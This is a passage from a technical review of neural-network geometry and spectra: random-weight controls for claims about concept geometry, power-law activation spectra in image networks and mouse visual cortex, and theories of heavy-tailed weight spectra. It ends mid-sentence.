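Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two independent random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions is the sum of n products, one per dimension. Each product is as likely to be positive as negative and has variance 1/n², so the sum has mean 0, variance 1/n and standard deviation 1/√n.

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 2 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71, and every angle is equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, it is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs are within two degrees of a right angle. Finding that two concepts have perpendicular vectors in such a model is therefore weak evidence of anything. A cosine of 0.5 would be far more interesting, since it is 32 standard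 deviations from zero.

Real embeddings are spread unevenly across directions, so their raw cosine similarities can be well above this baseline. Whitening, which removes correlations between dimensions, takes away much of that unevenness.

### Hierarchies of nonsense

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed that language models represent a hierarchy of concepts through right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Categories at the same level should form a *simplex*, a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. They tested this in Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories. They measured angles after whitening the model's unembedding vectors,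 which it uses to score each possible next token.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on other words. They first tested emotions and found "joy" roughly perpendicular to "sadness", though they had expected the two to point in opposite directions. That expectation is debatable, because opposites often occur in similar sentences. Their second test is more convincing. They made up five categories, filled each with around a hundred unrelated objects, and got similar right angles and a simplex. They also found these patterns for real animal categories after replacing Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones.

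A small example, adapted from Golechha and colleagues, shows why the right angles appear. Suppose six tokens, a to f, have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. We arbitrarily group a, b and c into a category called "blegg" and represent it by their average, (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of this average with a is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3. The difference between a and the average is therefore exactly perpendicular to the average. Any other grouping would give the same result.

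Whitening pushes a vocabulary towards this arrangement. Gemma has many more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make every pair exactly perpendicular, but in so many dimensions most pairs end up close to it. The simplex is even easier to get, because four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do.

A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique, suspected that the words in the nonsense categories might not be random enough because ChatGPT chose them. The test with untrained vectors avoids this problem. Neither test shows that Gemma lacks a representation of the hierarchy. Such a representation may have other geometric signs, but right angles and simplices alone can't establish that it exists.

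### A control for each case

A model with random weights has learned nothing, but it keeps the same architecture and processes the same text. If a pattern still appears, a second control that disrupts the text is needed to test whether the text produces it, as Heap and colleagues did with their changing embeddings. The other cases need different comparisons.

| Finding | Control | Evidence that would go beyond the control |
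|---|---|---|
| An SAE finds readable features | The same SAE on the same architecture with random weights | Features that cover varied tokens and reappear across SAEs |
| An SAE has found the model's own concepts | An SAE with a frozen random encoder or decoder | A large lead on probing and editing, as well as on variance explained |
| A probe can predict a property | The same probe on an untrained copy | A clearly higher score on new examples |
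| PCA shows a wave or horseshoe | Random walks of the same length, or random data that are equally smooth | Departures from the predicted waves or variances |
| Concept vectors are perpendicular | Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, in groups of the same size and with the same whitening | Cosines clearly closer to zero than in the random groups |
| Categories form a simplex | The same random groups, and untrained vectors | Some further property, such as distances that match the hierarchy |

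## Power-law spectra of activations

Random weights are a useful control for power laws too. Photographs already have power-law spectra, so an image network might just pass on the spectrum of its input. A recent theorem shows that a layer with random weights does this. Training can then change the exponent, and an exact formula describes the change for one simple kind of network.

### A random layer keeps the exponent

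Paquette and colleagues study a single layer with d units. Its input is a list of v numbers with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction). The k-th eigenvalue of the input covariance is proportional to k^−α, give or take a constant factor, and α is greater than 1. Each unit adds up the inputs using its own random Gaussian weights, then applies a polynomial of degree p to the sum, such as the square (p = 2) or the cube (p = 3). The theorem states that the k-th eigenvalue of the layer's output covariance satisfies

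λₖ ≍ [ (log(k + 1))^(p−1) / k ]^α,

where ≍ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between two positive constants, however large v and d are. This holds with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, for ranks up to a constant times d/(log d)^(p+1). At the remaining ranks the exponent is still α, but the size of the logarithmic factor is less certain.

If the layer only adds up its inputs (p = 1), there is no logarithm and the power law is unchanged. For higher degrees, the logarithm makes the spectrum a little flatter. But the logarithm grows more slowly than any power of k, so the exponent is still α in the limit.

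The proof is easiest to follow for p = 1. If Σ is the input covariance and W is the weight matrix, the output covariance is (1/d)WᵀΣW. Paquette and colleagues split the input directions into a head, roughly the d/log d directions with the most variance, and a tail, the rest. The layer has many more units than the head has directions, so the randomness of the weights mostly averages out, and each head eigenvalue changes by a factor between 1/2 and 3/2. The tail has more directions, but they have little variance. If α > 1, their combined effect is at most comparable to the smallest head eigenvalue.

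Squaring a weighted sum produces products of inputs. For example, (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² contains the term 2w₁w₂x₁x₂. A squaring layer therefore behaves much like a random linear layer whose inputs are the products xₐx_b, and the variance of such a product is proportional to (ab)^−α. To find the k-th largest of these variances, we count the pairs whose product ab is below some limit. There are 236 pairs of different positive whole numbers with a product of at most 100, so the 236th largest variance is proportional to 100^−α instead of 236^−α. The logarithm appears because the number of pairs with a product of at most X grows like X log X. With p factors, the count grows like X(log X)^(p−1). Terms with repeated inputs, such as x₁², are correlated with each other, and much of the proof is spent separating them and showing that they don't change the result.

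The products also let the power law extend to more ranks than the input had, because a thousand inputs form about half a million pairs. For p ≥ 2, the theorem therefore only requires v to be at least d^(1/p + ε) for any fixed ε > 0, so a squaring layer can have almost v² units.

The logarithm can mislead anyone who fits a line to a spectrum. There are 3,519 pairs with a product of at most 1,000. Between rank 236 and rank 3,519, the variance falls by a factor of 10^α while the rank rises by a factor of 15, so a line through those two points has an exponent of only about 0.85α. More data would not fix this, because the slope is shallower than its limit at every measurable rank. For a cubic activation, Paquette and colleagues calculate that the slope approaches the theorem's formula only at ranks of a billion or more.

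Real networks mostly use non-polynomial activations, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and images aren't Gaussian, but neither difference mattered much in simulations. With ReLU, the leading eigenvalues still fell as k^−α. CIFAR-10 photographs and Gaussian data with the same covariance gave spectra within a few percent of each other with ReLU, and within about 30% with a cubic activation. The covariance of the data therefore almost entirely determines the spectrum of a random layer, which is a clear case of strong inheritance.

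The condition that α is greater than 1 is harder to drop. When α was 0.5, simulations with a cubic activation gave a spectrum in which the eigenvalues from the linear part of the cube came first, followed by a sharp drop to those from products of three inputs. The eigenvalues on each side of the drop still had the exponent of the data, but no single power law described the whole spectrum.

### CIFAR-10 before and after training

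Paquette and colleagues also measured the spectrum at every layer of three kinds of image network, well beyond what the theorem covers. The networks were a plain network with four fully connected layers, a convolutional network (which applies the same small filters all over the image) and ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network with residual connections. After training, the networks classified about 58%, 87% and 84% of new images correctly, respectively.

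For each layer, they computed the covariance over all 50,000 training images and fitted a line between ranks 11 and 200. They left out the first ten ranks because, in a trained network, those mostly reflect the averages of the ten image classes. The images themselves have an exponent of 1.35.

| Network | Random weights | Trained, flattest layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.95 after four layers | 0.89 | 1.53 |
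| Convolutional | 1.05 to 1.39 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| ResNet-20 | 1.13 to 1.34 | 0.33 | 1.40 |

The spectrum of every layer was close to a power law, with or without training. The last layers of the trained networks were slightly steeper than the images, but this may not be due to learning. Paquette and colleagues warn that the drift is no larger than what the logarithmic factor can produce in one layer. When they squared or cubed Gaussian data with an exponent of 1.31 and fitted the same range of ranks, they got exponents between 1.06 and 1.17, even though the true exponent had not changed. A difference between 1.35 and 1.40 could easily be an effect of the fit. However, the logarithm always makes a spectrum flatter, so it can't explain why these last layers were steeper.

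The middle layers are better evidence that learning matters. In ResNet-20, training lowered one layer's exponent to 0.33, while no layer's exponent fell below 1.13 with random weights. At 0.33, the variance falls only by about half between rank 20 and rank 200, whereas for the images it falls by a factor of 22. Both versions of the network have the same architecture and received the same images, so the difference must come from training. The power law itself may well be inherited here, but a prediction of this layer's exponent from the images alone would be far off.

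### An exact solution for the effect of training

Nakamuta and Teramae obtained the exponents of their two-layer linear network from an exact solution. As before, the input variance λₖ falls as k^−α and the squared target strength θₖ² falls as k^−β. At training time t, the k-th eigenvalue of the hidden representation is

ρₖ(t) = σ²λₖ + σ²λₖRₖ(t),

where σ² is the variance of the first layer's initial weights. The term σ²λₖ is the inherited part, which random weights pass on from the input. The term with Rₖ(t) is the learned part. It starts at zero and grows as the network learns to reproduce the target along direction k.

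The full expression for Rₖ(t) is long, but it becomes much simpler if the second layer stays fixed and only the first one trains:

ρₖ(t) = σ²λₖ + (λₖθₖ²/c)(1 − e^(−cλₖt))².

The constant c depends on the size of the second layer's weights and on how the network scales its output. Three of the exponents follow directly from this formula:

- Early in training, 1 − e^(−cλₖt) is close to cλₖt, so the learned part is about cλₖ³θₖ²t². If it is already larger than the inherited part, the exponent is close to 3α + β. The extra factors of λₖ are there because the network learns high-variance directions faster.
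- Late in training, the exponential vanishes and the learned part settles at λₖθₖ²/c, which gives α + β.
- At high enough ranks, the inherited part is always larger, because the learned part falls faster with rank. The exponent there stays at α.

The fourth exponent appears only when both layers are trained. The learned part then ends up proportional to λₖ(√(1 + 4uₖ²) − 1), where uₖ is proportional to θₖ. When uₖ is small, the expression in brackets is close to 2uₖ², so the exponent is α + β as before. When uₖ is large, the expression is close to 2uₖ, so the learned part is proportional to λₖθₖ. Since θₖ falls as k^(−β/2), the exponent is then α + β/2.

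With α = β = 1, the exponent starts at 1, rises towards 4 and then settles at 2 or 1.5. These are limiting values, and a real spectrum may not get very close to them. For example, suppose only the first layer trains, with λₖ = θₖ² = 1/k, c = 1 and σ² = 0.01. The formula then gives the following local exponents, which measure how steep the spectrum is around a given rank.

| Rank | Start | t = 0.4 | t = 10 | End |
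|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.73 | 1.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

The steepening starts at the lowest ranks and moves to higher ranks. Rank 1 has settled by the time rank 10 is near its peak, and rank 1,000 hardly changes. The peak at rank 1 would be about 3.9 if σ² were a hundred times smaller.

Whether this happens depends on the training regime. Nakamuta and Teramae divide the network's output by a number γ, and 1/c is proportional to γ². If γ is small, tiny changes in the weights can produce the right output, which puts the network in the lazy regime. In the example, making γ a hundred times smaller would keep every exponent below 1.02 throughout training. The data and the target would be the same, and the network would still learn the task.

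### Nonlinear networks and the limits of the model

Nakamuta and Teramae's formula closely matched a simulated linear network with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 8,192 hidden units. When they added ReLU to the hidden units, the exponent still rose from α to α + β over a limited range of ranks in the feature-learning regime, and it stayed at α in the lazy regime.

This is encouraging, but the ReLU test was fairly easy. The target was still linear, and they measured the weighted sums before applying ReLU, so the result doesn't directly describe the spectrum that a further layer would receive. They also set α = β = 1 in every simulation, so an exponent of 2 is equally consistent with α + β, 2α or 2β. There is a proof of which formula is right for the linear network, but not for the ReLU version.

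The theory also assumes that the input directions with the most variance matter most for the task. This seems doubtful for photographs, because their highest-variance directions are broad patterns of light and dark, while telling a cat from a dog may depend on finer details.

Another problem is that the model has as many outputs as inputs. Nakamuta and Teramae consider this natural for language models and autoencoders, but a network that sorts images into ten classes has only ten outputs. With ten outputs, the learned part of the linear model could cover at most ten directions, so training would barely change the exponent between ranks 11 and 200. Yet training did change the spectra of the CIFAR-10 networks in that range.

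The change there was also often in a direction this model doesn't allow. Its learned part always falls with rank at least as fast as the inherited part, so training can make a spectrum steeper but never flatter. That might fit the last layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, but it can't explain why the exponent in a middle layer of ResNet-20 fell to 0.33. Explaining that drop would require something the model leaves out, such as more layers, nonlinear units or a target that isn't aligned with the inputs.

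The exact solution therefore doesn't yet explain the exponents in real networks. Other researchers have seen activation spectra change as image networks and large language models train. Weight matrices also have heavy-tailed spectra, which this model doesn't address.

### The visual cortex of mice

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, carried out the whitening experiment on mice that Nakamuta and Teramae cite. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in awake mice looking at 2,800 natural photographs, each shown twice. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, a later analysis of some of the same recordings, a microscope scanned 10 or 12 layers of tissue in turn, two and a half to three times per second, while the mouse was free to run on a floating ball.

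Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and ordinary PCA would count this noise as variance. Stringer and colleagues therefore used cross-validated PCA, which uses the two showings of each picture to estimate only the variance that repeats. The variance of the n-th component fell roughly as 1/n, following a power law with an exponent of 1.04.

The same scaling appeared when the mice saw whitened photographs, which rules out simple copying. The power law could still depend on image statistics, because only the test pictures were whitened and the mice had developed in an ordinary visual world. Whitening also removes only the correlations between pairs of pixels, so edges and shapes remain. The equivalent for a neural network would be to train it on normal images and whiten only the test images. In Nakamuta and Teramae's linear model, whitening the inputs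 after training removes the factor λₖ but leaves the amplification that the first layer has learned. Where this amplification dominates and mainly the first layer has trained, the spectrum would still be a power law, with exponent β. The model doesn't fit the mice perfectly, since it predicts that whitening lowers the exponent by α, and in the mice the exponent stayed near 1.

### The smoothness limit

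Stringer and colleagues proposed a different explanation, a compromise between efficiency and robustness. A population of neurons can carry the most information if its variance is spread evenly over many directions. But if the spectrum falls too slowly, tiny changes in a picture can cause large changes in activity. Stringer and colleagues proved that a response can't be smooth if its spectrum falls more slowly than a certain power law.

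We can see where such a limit comes from in the simple case where only an angle varies in the picture. We can write the neurons' response as a sum of waves, where the wave of frequency m has variance m^−α. Higher-frequency waves are steeper, so the average squared slope of the response is proportional to the sum of m² × m^−α over all frequencies. This sum is finite only if α is greater than 3.

If the pictures vary in d independent ways, the number of waves with frequency up to m grows as m^d. The wave at rank k then has a frequency of about k^(1/d), and the sum becomes the sum of k^(2/d − α), which is finite only if

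α > 1 + 2/d.

The limit is 3 for one dimension, 1.5 for four and 1.25 for eight. For natural photographs, which vary in many ways, it is close to 1. Stringer and colleagues predicted that simpler sets of pictures would give steeper spectra, and confirmed this in the mice. The spectrum for natural photographs, with a measured exponent of 1.04, would then be about as flat as a smooth response allows.

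If this is right, the exponent depends on the data, but through the number of dimensions along which the pictures vary rather than through their covariance spectrum. But the number of dimensions only sets a lower limit on the exponent. A much steeper spectrum would also allow a smooth code, so something else, such as pressure to use neurons efficiently, must keep the cortex's exponent near that limit.

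Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information in an optimal fashion*, question the need for smoothness. Using Fisher information, which measures how precisely one could work out the picture from the neurons' activity, they prove that a large population remains accurate even when its responses are not smooth. They instead derive the same power law from a balance between energy use and coding efficiency.

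### One power law or two

These explanations are all meant to account for an exponent close to 1, but *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) reanalyzes the same recordings and disputes that value. It reports a bias in cross-validated PCA. The method computes directions from the neurons' total activity, which includes noise, and then measures the repeatable variance along them. Noise can tilt these directions away from the ones with the most repeatable variance. In simulated recordings with a known exponent, the method's estimates were too low.

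Their alternative first estimates the average of the eigenvalues, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, using formulas that noise does not bias. It then looks for a spectrum that would produce those averages, so it does not need to estimate directions. In the simulations, this recovered the correct exponent.

They applied it to seven recordings from the original experiment and found that a single power law did not fit. A *broken power law*, with one exponent for the leading ranks and another for the rest, fitted better even after they allowed for its extra parameters. The exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 after that. Cross-validated PCA gave an average exponent of 1.01 on the same data. In the new spectrum, the first 357 components cover 75% of the variance, whereas a power law with an exponent of exactly 1 would take 902. The 2025 journal version keeps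 the broken power law as its main conclusion.

An exponent of 1.2 in the tail is still compatible with smooth responses, because it is above the limit. But it is no longer right at the limit, so the theory no longer predicts the measured value, which was its most impressive success. The original comparison with whitened images is less affected, since it depends on whether the spectrum changes and not on its exact exponent. Still, Pospisil and Pillow reanalysed the responses to natural images, so the comparison is worth repeating with the new method.

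Nakamuta and Teramae cite the broken power law as support for their view that the exponent depends on rank. It does support that general point, but their model would have trouble producing this spectrum. No exponent in the model can be lower than the exponent of the inputs, so a value of 0.5 at the leading ranks would require images with an exponent of 0.5 or less, whereas the exponent for CIFAR-10 is 1.35.

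Noise may be a better explanation. Pospisil and Pillow point to Atick and Redlich's earlier work on the most efficient linear code for a noisy input. The best code flattens the spectrum when there is little noise, but averages over inputs when there is a lot, which makes the spectrum steep. Noise in both the eye's input and the neurons might therefore produce a broken power law without requiring smoothness, but nobody has yet shown that it gives the measured exponents.

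## Heavy-tailed weight spectra and what produces them

Weight matrices have spectra too. Training usually starts from random weights, and mathematicians can predict the spectrum of a large random matrix almost exactly. Any departure from this prediction in a trained matrix must come from training, although it may originate in the data.

### The spectrum of random weights

Suppose a weight matrix W has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². The *Marchenko–Pastur law* describes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N when the matrix is large. With Q = N/M, their density is

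ρ(λ) = Q √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ)

between the edges λ₋ and λ₊, and zero elsewhere. The edges are

λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)².

The diagonal entries of WᵀW/N are the mean squares of the columns, which are all close to σ². The other entries measure how much the columns overlap, and random columns are nearly perpendicular. Without any overlap, every eigenvalue would equal σ². The small overlaps spread the eigenvalues out, and the spread is wider when Q, the ratio of rows to columns, is smaller. With σ² = 1, the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25 for Q = 4, and between 0 and 4 for Q = 1. The upper edge is sharp, so an eigenvalue of 10 would be a clear sign that the matrix isn't random.

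### From random to heavy-tailed

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) compared this law with the weights of trained networks. LeNet5, a small network from 1998 that reads handwritten digits, mostly followed it. In one layer, the law fitted the eigenvalues up to an edge at about 3.5, and a few separate spikes lay between 5 and 25. No version of the law fitted AlexNet, an image network from 2012, well. Its eigenvalues had no visible edge, and their density fell slowly, roughly as a power law.

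Researchers usually describe this tail by its density, which falls as λ^(−a), so a smaller tail exponent a means a heavier tail. The number of eigenvalues above λ falls as λ^(−(a−1)), so the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−1/(a−1)). A tail exponent of 2 corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the rank notation used for activation spectra, and a tail exponent of 3 corresponds to 0.5.

In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the fitted tail exponents ranged from 1.95 to 5.26. Across these and a set of language networks, more than 80% of layers had exponents between 2 and 4. Martin and Mahoney also tried exponential and log-normal curves, but a power law, sometimes with a cutoff at large values, always fitted better. Hodgkinson and colleagues caution that real data often can't distinguish a power law from similar distributions, so "heavy-tailed"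 is a safer description.

To see how the tail develops, Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, trained a reduced AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with nine batch sizes, from 500 images per step down to 2. They kept the data, architecture and learning rate the same. As the batch size fell, the spectrum of the first fully connected layer went through five phases. An extreme penalty on large weights could produce a sixth, which they call the "+1".

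| Phase | Eigenvalues | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Follow the Marchenko–Pastur law | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | A few lie just above the edge | 100 |
| Bulk and spikes | A few lie far above the edge | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail | Between 32 and 2 |
| Heavy-tailed | No clear edge remains | 2 |
| Rank-collapse | Many are zero | Extreme weight penalty |

Test accuracy mostly improved as batches got smaller. Martin and Mahoney call their theory *heavy-tailed self-regularization* because training itself seems to limit overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training set) without an added penalty.

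By the definitions used so far, learning creates this change, because the data were the same throughout. But it's unclear which part of learning is responsible, because smaller batches both make each step noisier and allow more steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes through them take 10,000 steps with batches of 500 and 2.5 million with batches of 2. Hodgkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment and made sure every network reached a training loss below 0.01. The tail still became heavier with smaller batches, so the original result wasn't just due to large-batch networks failing to learn the training set.

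### Large eigenvalues without large weights

Hodgkinson and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that trained weight matrices have heavy-tailed eigenvalues, although their individual weights are not heavy-tailed. Any explanation has to be consistent with both findings.

This is possible because many small weights can produce a large eigenvalue when they are coordinated. Suppose every weight in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix is 0.1. Then WᵀW has one eigenvalue of 10,000, and the rest are zero. If we give each weight a random sign, the weights are just as large, but the largest eigenvalue is only about 40, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts.

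The simplest explanation is that the weights are independent but a few of them are enormous. If the chance that a weight exceeds x in size falls as x^−μ, a single enormous weight w produces an eigenvalue of about w² on its own. The number of eigenvalues above λ then falls as λ^−μ/2, which gives a tail exponent of 1 + μ/2. (This holds for μ below 4. Above that, a large matrix goes back to the Marchenko–Pastur law.)

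One AlexNet layer has 4,096 × 4,096 weights and a spectrum with a tail exponent of 2.25. If heavy-tailed individual weights produced that exponent, their distribution would need μ = 2.5. The largest of the 17 million weights would then typically be about 350 standard deviations from zero, compared with between five and six for normally distributed weights. Weights that large would be hard to miss, so heavy-tailed individual weights don't explain the spectrum. Martin and Mahoney use heavy-tailed random matrices to model strongly correlated weights, and say that the individual weights need not be heavy-tailed.

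### Noise that multiplies

A more interesting idea goes back to the mathematician Harry Kesten, who in 1973 studied random processes of the form

w(new) = a·w(old) + b,

where a and b are random and a new pair applies at each step. Even if w usually shrinks, a run of large values of a can make it grow very large.

Suppose that b is 1, and that a is 2 with probability 1/3 and 1/2 with probability 2/3. In the long run, moves from around x up to 2x must balance moves from around 2x down to x. Halving is twice as likely as doubling, so for large x there must be half as many values near 2x as near x. The chance of exceeding x is therefore roughly proportional to 1/x, which is a power law, even though neither a nor b is ever larger than 2.

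SGD can behave in this way. For a single weight w that predicts y from x with loss (wx − y)²/2, a step on one example gives

w(new) = (1 − ηx²)·w(old) + ηxy.

If η = 0.5 and x follows a bell curve with variance 1, the factor in front of w is larger than 1 in size for about 5% of examples, those with x above 2 or below −2. Averaged over batches of 50, the factor is usually between 0.3 and 0.7 and almost never exceeds 1 in size. Small batches should therefore give heavier tails, as they did in the reduced AlexNet.

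This mechanism is a problematic explanation because it produces heavy-tailed weights. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) develops the idea for stochastic training in general and leaves heavy-tailed spectra as an unsolved problem. Hodgkinson and colleagues add that the effect seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. They suggest that a similar process acting directly on the eigenvalues might make the spectrum heavy-tailed without making the weights heavy-tailed, but nobody has worked this out.

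Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, did model the effect of noise directly on singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. They treat SGD's noise as equally strong in every direction. In their equations, the noise makes singular values repel each other, which spreads out the spectrum, while the loss pulls them back. They describe the result as having power-law tails, but their formula for the density of a singular value s is proportional to

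s^((m−n+1)/2) · e^(−cs²)

for an m by n matrix. The exponential eventually outweighs any power of s, so this isn't a power-law tail. In their experiments, the formula also predicted far fewer large singular values than they observed. They suspect that this is because real SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

### Large steps without noise

Heavy-tailed weight spectra can arise without noise from sampling batches. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained the first layer of a network with 1,500 hidden units and kept the second layer fixed. They used all 2,000 training examples at every step. Each input consisted of 1,000 independent random numbers with equal variance, and the target depended on only one direction in the input, apart from some random error in the labels.

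One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 left the spectrum almost unchanged. With a learning rate of 2,000, one eigenvalue separated from the bulk. This rate is reasonable here because the network's gradients are tiny. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, produced a similar outlier with a learning rate of 1.

The spike appears because the first gradient pushes all the hidden units by different amounts along nearly the same input direction, the one that predicts the target. The update is therefore close to a matrix with a single nonzero singular value. Adding a large enough multiple of such a matrix to a random one creates one outlying eigenvalue.

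With more large steps, the spike and the bulk interact, the edge blurs and a heavy tail forms. Both optimizers could produce a heavy tail in 10 steps. Smaller steps took much longer. In one comparison, a tail that appeared after 10 steps at a learning rate of 1 needed up to 10,000 steps at 0.1. Networks that predicted new examples well tended to have tail exponents between 2 and 2.5.

This is the clearest evidence that learning can create a heavy tail. The inputs have a flat covariance spectrum and the target depends on one direction, so the data contain no power law for the weights to inherit. However, the theory covers only the first step, and the later change from spike to tail is an experimental finding in a small network.

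Two later papers study that change. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) examines how many steps separate the spike from the tail. It notes that one run may develop a tail at step 5 and another at step 190, yet both may end with similar exponents, so we can learn little from a final exponent about how the tail arose. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves a result about when the tail appears under Adam without batch noise, in a simplified model with Gaussian data. It explicitly does not claim that Adam always produces a heavy tail.

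Batch noise isn't sufficient to produce a heavy tail either. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) compares three outcomes of training a two-layer network: a nearly unchanged spectrum, a bulk with one spike, and a heavy tail. SGD with a large learning rate produced only the spike, while Adam produced the heavy tail. The networks with heavy tails predicted new examples better than the other two kinds. In a harder version of the task, where the target depended on five directions, the trained weight matrix had five large outliers as well as a heavy-tailed bulk. The leading 100 directions of the heavy-tailed part aligned with the target, so the tail contained something the network had learned and wasn't just a side effect of large steps.

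### Power laws in the inputs

The covariance spectrum of photographs follows a power law, and image networks might inherit their heavy-tailed weight spectra from it. This could happen even if the weights themselves aren't heavy-tailed. Suppose each row of W is a Gaussian vector with the same covariance as the images. The spectrum of WᵀW then follows the images' covariance spectrum, while each weight has a Gaussian distribution. If the pixels have similar variances, the distribution of all the weights together isn't heavy-tailed either.

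The objection from Hodgkinson and colleagues, that exponents differ between architectures trained on the same data, shows only that data covariance isn't the sole cause. The measurements behind it are also less clear-cut than they first appear. These are Martin and Mahoney's tail exponents for the final layers of several networks, all trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Layer shape | Tail exponent | Better fit |
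|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 4,096 × 1,000 | 2.83 | Power law |
| VGG11 with batch normalization | 4,096 × 1,000 | 2.99 | Power law |
| VGG16 | 4,096 × 1,000 | 2.09 | Power law with cutoff |
| VGG16 with batch normalization | 4,096 × 1,000 | 3.03 | Power law |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 × 1,000 | 3.54 | Power law |
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 × 1,000 | 3.52 | Power law |
| Inception v3 | 2,048 × 1,000 | 4.48 | Power law |

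Adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, raised the exponent by 0.94 in VGG16 but by only 0.16 in VGG11. In VGG16, one of the two spectra has a cutoff and the other doesn't, so comparing them by a single exponent may not be fair. Inception v3 differs from ResNet-50 in a layer of the same size, but Martin and Mahoney describe Inception v3's spectrum as slightly double-humped, which could also distort the fit.

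Another gap in the argument is that networks trained on the same photographs don't give their final layers the same inputs, because the earlier layers transform the photographs differently. The final weights could copy the covariance of their own inputs perfectly and still have different exponents in different architectures. We would then have to explain where the activation spectra came from.

The theorem behind the objection also concerns matrices of features, such as activations, whereas the measured exponents are for weights. When Hodgkinson and colleagues apply their model to activations, the "data covariance" is the covariance of the labels. The ten classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so the label covariance has ten equal eigenvalues and no power law for the activations to inherit.

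The experiments on batch size and step size are better evidence that the spectrum doesn't come from the data alone. In them, the spectrum changes while the data and architecture stay fixed, so the evidence doesn't depend on comparing exponents between layers with different inputs.

### Power laws in the target

The heavy tail may also come from the target. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks whose inputs have no structure but whose target has a power law built in. In one of its models, each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs. Apart from a constant, the network computes xᵀSx, where S is proportional to WᵀW and W is the matrix of hidden-unit weights. S can have as many eigenvalues as there are inputs, so even a task with a single output, like this one, can contain a long power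 law.

The target has the same form, with a matrix S* whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^−γ. Training minimizes the squared error plus weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. That sum is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of S, so the penalty favours solutions with few nonzero eigenvalues.

The best solution turns out to be a noisy copy of the target. To find its spectrum, we take the spectrum of

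S* + δZ,

where Z is a random symmetric matrix and δ measures the noise from labels and limited data. We then subtract a constant from every eigenvalue and replace any negative results with zero. The constant grows with the strength of weight decay.

Suppose the target eigenvalues are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, with δ = 1. The noise alone would give a bulk of eigenvalues between −2 and 2. It also shifts each target eigenvalue s above 1 to s + 1/s, so the first four become 10.1, 5.2, 3.63 and 2.9. If weight decay subtracts 2, the noise bulk disappears and the first four learned eigenvalues are 8.1, 3.2, 1.63 and 0.9. With less weight decay, part of the noise bulk would remain.

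With enough data, the learned spectrum has the target's tail, and its density falls as λ^−(1+1/γ). A target with γ = 1 gives a tail exponent of 2 for any strength of weight decay within this regime. The tail comes from a statistic of the data's targets, not its inputs. With too little data or too much weight decay, either all the eigenvalues are zero or only a few outliers remain. Defilippis and colleagues therefore recover several of Martin and Mahoney's phases by changing the amount of data and the weight decay, without changing the batch size.

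This model is consistent with ordinary weights, because the target's eigenvectors point in random directions and each one spreads over many inputs. But it is hard to reconcile with the final layers of the ResNets, whose tail exponents are around 3.5. The target's total strength is finite only if γ is above 1/2, which keeps the exponent below 3.

The analysis also describes the best possible solution, not the path that SGD or any other optimizer takes towards it. It uses its formulas beyond the conditions under which they have been proved, although they matched simulations with up to 800 inputs. It would be useful to know whether real tasks have power-law targets in this sense, since the matrix S* is not given outside such a model.

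Kothapalli and colleagues got heavy tails by taking large steps on a target with one direction, while this model gets them from a power-law target without taking any steps. Both setups use inputs with a flat covariance spectrum, so heavy tails can arise in at least two ways without a power law in the inputs, and both might occur in a real network.

### Eigenvectors with less freedom

Hodgkinson and colleagues propose that heavy tails can also come from restrictions on the directions eigenvectors can take. They call this reduced eigenvector entropy, and it affects the tail through the spacing of the eigenvalues.

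In an ordinary random matrix, eigenvalues repel each other. A symmetric two-by-two matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b off it has eigenvalues that differ by

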